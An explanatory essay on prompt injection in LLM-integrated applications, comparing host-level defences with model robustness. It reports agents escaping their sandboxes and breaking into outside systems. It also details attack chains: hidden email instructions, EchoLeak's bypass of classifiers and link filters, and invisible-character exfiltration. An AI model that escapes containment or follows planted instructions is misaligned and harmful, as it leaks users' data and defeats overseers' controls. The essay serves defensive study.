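# Securing applications that contain a language model: the model's job or the host system's?

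## How a language model in an application comes to act with the user's authority

An LLM-integrated application is a program, such as a mail client or a browser, that lets a large language model (LLM) read its data and call its functions. The model takes in text and produces text. The host system is everything that determines what this output can do: the application, the browser, the operating system and the network controls. LLM-integrated applications spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, first as search chatbots and plugins, then as assistants inside office software and code editors.

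Applications that contain a language model read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming emails and comments in code files. This text can steer the model, and the model's output can then trigger functions that run with the user's permissions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Engineers disagree about whether to rely on models that resist such text or on host systems that limit what a misled model can do.

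### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the assistant in her mail program to summarise today's mail. The host builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, followed by descriptions of the available functions (here searching the mailbox, reading a message, looking up addresses and sending a message) and then her request. The model continues this text with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here to fetch the messages that arrived today. The host recognises the format, runs the function, appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The next output may be another tool call or the finished summary.

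An agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent mail, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That one-sentence request involves a search, several retrievals and a write to disk.

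All of this happens under the user's account. The host signed in to the mail server when she opened the program, and it sends every tool call over that connection, so the server treats each request as hers.

Suppose one of today's messages comes from a stranger and contains, below an ordinary greeting, a paragraph in white text on a white background. In it, the stranger tells the assistant to find the latest message from the bank, send it to an address given in the paragraph, and leave the stranger's message out of the summary. The host fetches this message with the others and appends it to the prompt, which now contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's paragraph as one sequence of text. If the model then outputs a call to the send function, the host executes it just as it would a call the user wanted.

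The host can mark the mail as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Software engineers solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, decades ago. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into the command it sends to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they only ever predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Developers can put the mail between markers, or train the model to give priority to their own instructions. Both make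 the model less likely to follow the stranger's paragraph, but neither creates an enforced boundary between instructions and data.

A blanket rule against following instructions found in content would also break useful behaviour. An agent asked to summarise an issue in a bug tracker may read on the page that the issue depends on a second one, and summarise both. Tool documentation is outside text too, and an agent must follow it to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish these cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents have trouble determining where text came from.

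### Indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In the early, direct cases, the attacker was the user, who typed something that made a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions or drop its content rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks that someone else writes and that reach the model in content it reads, and named them indirect prompt injection.

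They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, read the address book and store notes. In one demonstration, the assistant reads an email containing planted text, looks up the user's contacts and forwards the text to them, so the prompt spreads as a computer worm to any assistant that reads their email. In another, planted text makes the assistant save part of the attack to its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaves normally until the user asks it to read the notes, which restarts the attack.

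These two demonstrations used mock tools and prepared content. Others targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers hid a prompt in the page's code that told the model to get the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion. After a question about the weather, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and work, learned that he was a journalist, and later offered him a link containing a code made from his name. Nobody had scripted these steps. At that time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same kind of text when it came from a page. The attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes program code, worked less well, and the planted comments lost much of their effect in larger projects.

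The work is a set of worked examples on models from early 2023, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed today. Its lasting contribution is to show that an attacker needs only a place to put text that the assistant will later read, not an account or access to the victim's machine.

### Older ideas about programs and their rights

Security engineers have studied programs that misuse legitimate rights since at least the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to the mail assistant. Least privilege gives a program only the rights its present task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, whatever its cause. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, and therefore a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The mail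 host lacks this, because it can establish whose account a request uses but not whose words led to it. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses everything it has not expressly allowed. A filter that blocks mail containing "ignore previous instructions" instead allows everything it has not expressly blocked, and an attacker can rephrase the instruction in countless ways.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of a program misusing its rights. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record which features of the language people used in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", the right to write to files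 in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and gave it as the file for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a fault in each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people were entitled to put files in SYSX. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license.

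He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare's engineers first added a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler ask to open a file on the user's authority alone, which would have saved BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the system had to protect more than files. The field took the term "confused deputy" from this story to mean a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them.

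In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credentials for that request, and the system grants or refuses it according to the account the program runs under. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy.

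Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to give. Unix can do something close to this today. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a fix in which a small launcher program with few rights of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never handles the name.

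The mail assistant is a deputy in Hardy's sense, standing between the user and everyone who can send her mail. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can find the two places where the compiler writes a file and fix which capability each one uses, but a model has no such places. If it holds several capabilities, only the text in the prompt ties each one to its purpose, and that text includes the stranger's paragraph. Miller and colleagues had already warned that removing ambient authority makes an unconfused deputy possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a program that tries every capability it holds is in danger again. It therefore matters a good deal how many capabilities the host gives a model.

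A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program attempts. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a forerunner in which a hardware register holds the start and length of a program's memory, the hardware checks every memory reference against that register, and only a supervisor program can change it. The most important part of a modern sandbox for preventing mail theft is egress control, which limits where a program can send data over the network.

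In that old design the register and the supervisor belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. Engineers try to keep this base small and predictable. If the safety of the user's mail depends on the model ignoring planted text, the model is also part of the base, which Christodorescu and colleagues regard as the central difficulty. A check that refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests would be good enough for a spam filter, but not for stopping an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure until a request gets through.

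The last of the older ideas is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks movements that the labels forbid. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few systems of the time attempted it. One that did, ADEPT, gave every output file the highest classification among the data that went into it. Labels of origin also address the confused deputy problem, because they can show that a stranger's text influenced a request made with the user's rights. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formalise this link in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which defines what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relates that to the integrity of information flow.

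### The mail assistant with three sets of rights

Comparing versions that use the same model is the easiest way to see how much these ideas help. In each version below, the model receives the stranger's message and follows it.

**The assistant can read and send everything.** The attacker can make the assistant send him any message in the user's mailbox. This is called exfiltration, which means moving private data to where the attacker can read it. He can also make the assistant write to her contacts in her name, spreading the planted text to them. The summary she sees may mention none of this. Least privilege would have ruled out this design, because an assistant doesn't need permission to send mail in order to summarise it.

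**The assistant cannot send.** The host leaves out the send function and signs in with read-only access. Any attempt to send then fails, however persuasive the planted text is, which stops both the forwarding and the worm. The data can still leak if the model writes a link into the summary with a line from the bank's message in its address, because clicking the link sends that line to the attacker's server. If the mail program loads images automatically, an image's address can leak the line without a click. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, attackers used this method against ChatGPT's macOS app, putting the user's data in the web address of an invisible image. A tool that opens web pages or runs searches can leak data the same way, although a permission list would class it as reading.

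To close these channels, the host needs egress control over what the program displays as well as over its tools. For instance, it can refuse to load remote images and remove links that the model composed. The attacker can still make the model omit or misreport a message in its summary, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat's account of search results. No permission governs this, because the user asked for a summary of text that the attacker partly wrote.

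**The assistant holds a capability to reply to one person.** The user now asks for the summary and also asks the assistant to tell her colleague Ruth that she will attend the two o'clock meeting. The host creates a capability to send a single reply to Ruth. The model writes the text of the reply but has no field for an address. The host must derive the capability from the user's request before any mail enters the prompt, or the stranger could influence what the host grants.

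The capability fixes the recipient and the number of messages, but not their content. The attacker can no longer have mail sent to himself, unless he is Ruth or has broken into her mailbox, but he can still influence what the reply to Ruth says. It could quote the bank's message, which Ruth should not see, ask her in the user's name to pay an invoice into a new account, or carry the planted text to her own assistant, which may have wider rights. The channels through links and images also stay open unless the host has closed them.

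Restricting the content takes information-flow control, or a rougher rule that David C takes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: once a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant loses the right to answer Ruth as soon as it reads the stranger's mail, so it cannot send the reply the user legitimately asked for. The host can avoid this by running the model twice. One run writes to Ruth from the user's sentence alone, and the other reads the day's mail without any right to send. This is easy when the reply does not depend on the mail. If the user had asked the assistant to send Ruth the summary, the model would have had to process the stranger's text to write the reply, and the host would have had to refuse the request or accept the risk.

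## The argument for fixing the host and the argument for fixing the model

Engineers who want the host to secure the application accept that some useful requests, such as sending Ruth a summary of the day's mail, will fail. Those who want the model to secure it would let the assistant write the summary and rely on it to disregard the planted paragraph. Few of them would give up either layer, but they disagree about which one must still protect the application when the other fails.

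### The argument for the host

1. No known method makes a language model separate instructions from data reliably, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually mislead it.
2. A misled model can do harm only through rights that the host has granted.
3. The host must therefore limit those rights, so that the harm stays small whatever the model outputs.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that "LLMs follow instructions in content" and adds that people want models for exactly this reason. Vendors sell filters, known as guardrails, that they claim catch 95 per cent of attacks, but Willison argues that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade".

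Using a second model to guard the first has the same problem. Willison called the idea "fundamentally flawed" in 2022 and cited a planted text by Marco Bueno that gives the assistant an order, then asks any injection detector to report that no injection took place. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how a more careful version, DataSentinel, failed. It gives a second model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key after reading the suspect text. If planted instructions divert the model, it does not return the key and the host rejects the text. DataSentinel caught existing attacks almost perfectly. But the key and the suspect text share one prompt, so an attacker who knows the scheme can write text that makes the model both return the key and carry out the planted task.

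None of this proves that separation is impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up by Fernandes, Jha and others from the same group, only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences. It bases this conjecture on the fact that researchers repeatedly broke the defences others built into image classifiers, and have since done the same to defences built into language models.

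*Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) defends the premise about rights most bluntly. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, concedes that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but says "it's almost never the root cause". He regards it as a delivery mechanism, and one of his headings reads "The Real Bug is the Impact of the Injection". In the mail example, he would presumably report the unrestricted send function or the automatically loaded image. He complains that calling prompt injection the vulnerability costs bug hunters money and leads developers to fix the wrong things first.

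Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied a day later. He restates Thacker's position with the analogy of a hose that only delivers poisoned water to a garden, then rejects that position under the subtitle "Not all vulnerabilities have patches". MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, partly supports each of them. Its entry covers programs that build prompts from data outsiders can control, and it lists "prompt injection" as an "attack-oriented term". MITRE also notes there that the model often has no way to identify malicious instructions.

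The argument for fixing the host doesn't depend on Thacker's terminology, because a host can block an injection's effects even if the injection is a vulnerability. But the premise is slightly too broad, since limiting the model's rights can't prevent a summary that misreports its source.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the strongest version of this argument, that designers must treat the model as "an untrusted component", as an operating system treats any program it runs. If the host enforces explicit rules, a developer can read the rule that blocked a request and check the enforcing code against a specification. She can also tighten a rule without allowing anything it already blocked, as long as the enforcement stays correct. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before.

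Vendors' own repairs lend the argument some support. Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers found this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left, which is a change to the host rather than the model.

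### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The stranger's attack on the mail assistant relied on all three. If any one is missing, the theft fails, no matter how thoroughly the text misleads the model.

Willison addresses users as much as developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. A user may install one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, without either maker knowing about the other tool. Sometimes a single tool has all three properties. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests, which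 are proposed code changes that others can see. Willison concludes that "The LLM vendors are not going to save us!" and tells users to avoid combining the three properties.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), named after a policy of the Chromium browser project, turns a similar list into a rule for developers. The list has three items: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent may do no more than two of these within a session "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). If a task needs all three, the agent requires supervision, such as a person approving its actions, according to a summary in Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

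Meta's list is broader than Willison's because "changing state" includes deleting files or placing an order, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. But Meta's diagram goes too far by labelling every pair of properties "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' posts and can publish its own could still spread planted text, even without access to anything sensitive. Counting properties by session leaves another gap, because planted text can stay in an agent's notes, as in the demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, until a session where it can do harm. The host would have to treat the notes as untrusted input.

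Human approval can also fail. Christodorescu and colleagues count people among the weak links of any secure system, because a user may approve a request she does not understand.

The rule is also provisional. Until researchers make models robust enough, it limits what the host lets the model do, so Meta relies on the host for now and leaves the long-term fix to the model. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed Meta's statement that prompt injection is a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and said some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed it could be fixed.

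### Data and commands in one channel

Schneier's May 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares language models to the American telephone network of the 1960s. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call without paying, and a hacker named John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained because commands to the switch travelled along the same path as callers' voices. Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, so that whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

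Schneier finds the same mixing of data and commands in SQL injection and in buffer overflows, where an overlong piece of data ends up running as program code. Engineers can separate the two in those systems, but he writes that "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", because users want the data to change what the model does. He expects piecemeal defences, with vendors able to block each attack once someone has publicised it but nobody able to block the whole class.

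This mostly supports fixing the host, since it explains why the failures of trained models might not be temporary. Schneier himself lists access controls among the available defences, and suggests that a narrow model that reads number plates may suit a traffic camera better than a general one that acts on written signs.

Two points in Schneier's essay favour fixing the model. AT&T's successful repair was a redesign of the faulty component, and Schneier expects that "someday" a researcher will work out how to separate the two paths in AI systems as well. His explanation of why the mixture is useful also counts against strict hosts. If people want an assistant because it acts on what it reads, a host that stops outside text from influencing any decision removes part of what they wanted.

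### The argument for the model

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, making models robust is still "the dominant viewpoint in the community". The argument for it begins with what users ask for. Meta introduces its rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that summarises unread mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context, and sends replies. The bot needs private data, outside text and the power to act all at once, and without any one of them it would be a different and less useful product. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, writes that people don't "fully appreciate yet" how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. His examples of private data include customer records and invoices, and his examples of untrusted input include customers' emails and suppliers' documents. An assistant that compares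 a supplier's invoice with the company's records and writes back about a discrepancy handles both private data and untrusted input, and sends the result outside the company.

The right permissions depend on what the user meant, which she expresses in ordinary language. A host cannot enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" if it cannot tell what is sensitive, and the same salary figure may be routine in a message to the accountant but a leak in a message to a client. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages cannot express such terms. Despite their title, Christodorescu and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model "could reason or look through its vast body of knowledge" to judge whether completing a task might cause a security failure.

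A host also cannot tell a wanted message from an unwanted one when both use the same permitted call. The reply to Ruth that confirms the meeting and the reply that quotes the bank's message have the same sender, recipient and function. Only something that reads the text can tell that the user would never have sent the second. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized", but uses it to argue for more controls around the agent, including checks on whose behalf it acts.

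Commenters on Schneier's essay made another version of the argument. One, who signed as Bob, pointed out that people can trick human assistants too, and that a machine only has to be nearly as good as a person at the task. Another, Jay, said that if a stranger asked for the boss's most important emails, a good assistant would ask for confirmation or alert the company's security staff. Companies do rely on employees for this sort of judgement. Schneier replied that what matters is whether human and AI assistants make the same kinds of mistakes, since people have millennia of experience with human ones. One could add that a text that misleads a model may work on every copy of it, while a stranger has to deceive each secretary separately.

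At least one large vendor has acted on its confidence in model judgement. Willison reported that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several paid plans. In this mode, a model assesses the actions that the agent proposes. Willison also reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic does not rely on the model alone, since Claude Code also has permission rules and an optional sandbox. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise points companies that deploy agents towards sandboxes and least privilege.

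The argument for fixing the model shows that some decisions require understanding language, but not that a model can make them correctly while reading text an attacker wrote to influence it. Both sides could be right in criticizing each other, in which case nobody can yet make an assistant like Email-Bot both safe and fully automatic.

### Four difficulties for a secure host

Christodorescu and colleagues favour system-level defences, but most of their paper explains why the established ones fit agents badly. They begin with the trusted computing base. Operating systems depend completely on the processor's no-execute bit, which marks memory whose contents must never run as code. The paper asks readers to imagine building on a bit that worked only with some probability. When a model's training provides the protection, engineers cannot prove that it will always hold, and attackers can use optimisation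 methods to search for harmless-looking inputs that defeat it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends moving the model out of the trusted base. Some component must still translate the user's request into rules, however, and in current designs that component is often another language model. If those rules grant too much access, a host that enforces them correctly will still allow actions it should block.

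The next difficulty is that an agent's permissions have to change with every task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, so Android can show its permissions to the user once, at installation. An agent has no fixed purpose. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or to her browser session. Then she asks for a summary of the same issue. The host could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If the host keeps the memory, it has to choose the new permissions while the prompt contains text written by strangers. How to write such rules, and who should write them, is itself a research problem.

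It is also unclear where the host should check. An operating system can decide which files a browser may write, but it has no information about cookies, which the browser handles. Each layer enforces the rules it has enough information to apply. A browser agent turns a sentence directly into clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen means little. ceLLMate, a research system, checks the web requests that the clicks produce, using information from the website's developers about what each request does. A request to post a comment looks the same whichever button triggered it. This approach works for browsers, but an agent may also use a command line or a program interface, and complete mediation would have to cover those routes too.

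Finally, some legitimate instructions arrive during the task, in linked bug reports or tool manuals for example. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with programs that load extra code while running. Web browsers do this constantly and have special protections for it, such as Content Security Policy, which limits the scripts a page may load, and sandboxed frames, which keep third-party content apart from the rest of the page. These protections work because the browser knows the address each script came from and can confine the script. An agent can't reliably tell where an instruction in its prompt came from or confine its effects.

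Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the model open to attack, because data must influence what the model does if the model is to act on it at all. The paper describes tool descriptions that include poisoned "canonical examples" of how to call the tool. A model that obeys no instruction in the description may still imitate the examples and fill in the attacker's values.

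### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and tools, and records which security principles each one violated. It lists secure information flow as violated in all eleven, while the other violated principles vary from attack to attack.

| Target or attack | What planted text made the system do | Other principles violated |
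|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Put private data into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Open its whole file system to the internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT for macOS | Store instructions in its memory that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Edit its own settings so that the attacker's commands ran | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Run a script in the user's browser that stole her login token | Complete mediation |
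| Terminal DiLLMa | Print control codes that the terminal executed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal data from a logged-in site into the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Devin, secret leaks | Send stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leak credentials after reading a ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leak keys through the network lookups of a permitted command | Least privilege |
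| AI ClickFix | Paste a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

Information flow thus appears eleven times, least privilege six, complete mediation three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link twice each. Tamper resistance means that attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base. These counts depend on judgement. In their text, Christodorescu and colleagues add complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor. The later paper's text adds least privilege for ChatGPT's memory, because the app could contact any server at any time. That would bring least privilege to seven.

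Depending on the count, least privilege alone leaves four or five attacks unaddressed, because the authors identified no excessive right in them. In the Operator case, the agent was investigating a GitHub issue when it followed a link to the attacker's page, which directed it to another site where the user was logged in. It then navigated, clicked, copied and pasted, all of which a browser agent needs to do. A rule confining the agent to GitHub for this task would have stopped the attack, but the host would have had to derive that rule from the request, and deriving task-specific policies is an unsolved problem.

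Some tasks require access to a secret that an attacker wants. For example, a coding agent may need a key to upload a finished program to a server. The principle of least privilege permits this because the task requires the key. But the agent could also send the key somewhere else, and preventing that requires a rule about where the key may go.

The tally cannot show how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper and looks for this kind of flaw. "Information flow" also covers two different failures. In the Claude Code attack, secrets reached an outsider, while for Devin's exposed ports the paper cites the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown origin. A category broad enough to include both will apply to almost any prompt injection, so finding it in all eleven attacks is less significant than it looks.

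Applying information-flow control to a model is hard because, when several labelled texts enter the prompt, the host can only assume that all of their labels apply to the output. A summary of the day's mail that includes messages from a bank and a stranger would then count as both confidential and untrusted. After a few more steps, everything the agent produces would carry every label. Researchers might narrow the labels by removing one input at a time and measuring whether the agent's actions change. Until such methods work, the host needs someone to decide when to authorise exceptions.

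### When the sandbox itself fails

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the cryptographer Matthew Green for another objection, that a sufficiently skilled agent will find the weak points in whatever confines it. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's own safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents passed messages between sandboxes and reached the internet through a shared service for fetching software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

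The paper replies that the host failed to apply its own principles. The package service could make requests that the agents could not, and the agents could write to storage that all the sandboxes shared. The paper argues that these failures do not show that containment is futile. A defender of model training could likewise say after any successful injection that the approach was sound but poorly executed. That defense is somewhat stronger for the host, because engineers can find and close the path through the package service, while nobody can list the sentences that will mislead a model. But the package service had become part of OpenAI's trusted computing base, and a large general-purpose service is hard to check.

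## Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data leaked through mail and documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it works much like the imagined mail assistant. When an employee asks a question, the host searches her mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and company sites, and adds to the prompt any passages that seem relevant. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search runs with her permissions. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who can email an employee can place text where the search may find it.

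### The leak of 2024

*Microsoft Copilot*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes a data theft attack he disclosed in August 2024. The attack began with an email or shared document containing instructions for Copilot. When the user asked Copilot about that text, the model followed the instructions and searched the user's mailbox for other messages. In Rehberger's demonstrations, it found sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

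In the planted text, Rehberger also told the model to put what it had found into the address of a link. Readable private text there might have alarmed the user, so he had the model encode it in Unicode characters that correspond to ordinary letters but are invisible on the screen, and he included an example for it to copy. The link looked harmless, and clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server.

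Rehberger needed that click because Microsoft had already fixed a flaw that leaked data without any action by the user. He had found that flaw a year earlier in the way Bing Chat displayed images.

In January 2024 he reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. In February he sent the complete chain, and Microsoft opened a case. By July his demonstration no longer worked. Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed, but he noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links. Planted text could still steer the model, so the fix he could observe was in the host system.

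Both layers had failed. The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the host let it search the mailbox and display a link without asking the user to approve either step. Rehberger recommended that Microsoft end automatic tool calls and stop rendering the invisible characters and, ideally, links. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend cleaning the output and asking for human approval whenever the agent accesses sensitive data. They consider these defences incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. Approval would also be tiresome in a mail program, where almost every request involves private messages.

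### EchoLeak and the barriers it passed

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported an attack on Copilot that needed no click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the attacker sends an email and the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. If the host retrieves the email as relevant, the model receives the attacker's planted instruction to take the most sensitive material already in the prompt. The prompt contains the earlier conversation and everything the host retrieved to answer the question, so the model does not have to search for anything else.

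The attacker can't know what she will ask. Retrieval systems commonly split long texts into pieces and pick those closest in meaning to the question, so Aim's researchers wrote a long email with sections on several office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know which retrieval method Copilot used, but in their tests it fetched the email for questions on various topics.

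The email then had to pass three barriers.

1. **The injection classifier.** Microsoft ran a trained classifier to stop planted instructions before they reached the assistant's model. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier missed it. Ravia blames a shortage of good examples to train on, since real attacks can vary endlessly in topic, tone and language. The host ran this barrier, but it had the weakness of a model. Ordinary mail is full of instructions to the reader, and the classifier had to guess which ones an assistant might follow.

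2. **The removal of external links.** The host deleted outside links from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation in which the address of a link can stand directly after the link's text or separately, further down. The filter recognised only the first form. Images use nearly the same notation, so the same omission let the model include an image whose address contained private data. This was a host control, and it failed through an ordinary programming oversight.

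3. **The page's rule on image sources.** Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy that let the browser load images only from listed domains, most of them Microsoft's own. The browser therefore refused to contact the attacker's server. The researchers looked through the permitted domains for a service that would contact it for them. One in SharePoint did, but only after the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams did so without any such condition. This barrier, too, belonged to the host.

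The browser enforced the third rule as written, but the rule only governed where the browser sent its requests. The data left through a permitted domain, where the Teams service forwarded the browser's request to an address the attacker had chosen. The service was itself a confused deputy, with internet access that Copilot's page lacked. OpenAI's agents later escaped their sandboxes through a package service with the same kind of extra access.

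Copilot normally names the documents it used, which might have led the employee to the email. The researchers asked the "recipient" not to mention the email, citing compliance reasons, and the model left it out. The host could have prevented this by listing the retrieved messages itself, whatever the model wrote.

Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares it to the misuse of a privileged Unix program, which makes Copilot a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. He proposes a guardrail that detects such violations while the assistant runs. Aim had developed one, so it had a commercial interest in the idea. Such a guardrail might also fail in the same way as Microsoft's classifier.

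Ravia and Willison (2025) disagree about how new the attack was. Ravia calls it the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application that causes concrete damage, and says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious text or tightly limited what data could leave. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's distinction is real, but sending data out through an image address was already a known technique. The attack is more useful as evidence about defences, because it got past several recommended ones in a working product. It doesn't show how often criminals use such attacks. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

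The flaw was listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which treats it as a defect in Microsoft's product rather than a mistake by the user. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, according to the record reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, because it did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component or damage to the integrity of data. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general class for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in output. This class fits the link filter well, since Markdown has special elements that a program can find, but it fits the email less well because a request in English has no such elements.

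### Microsoft's repairs and its account of its defences

Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked notation from incoming outside content. It adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Stripping the images and links closes a known route for leaks. Excluding external communications limits which texts can appear together in one prompt, but makes Copilot somewhat less useful.

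In a general account of its defences against indirect prompt injection, published in July 2025, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The probabilistic defences include careful developer instructions, a classifier called Prompt Shields, and Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The host can put random delimiters around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it. In each case the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

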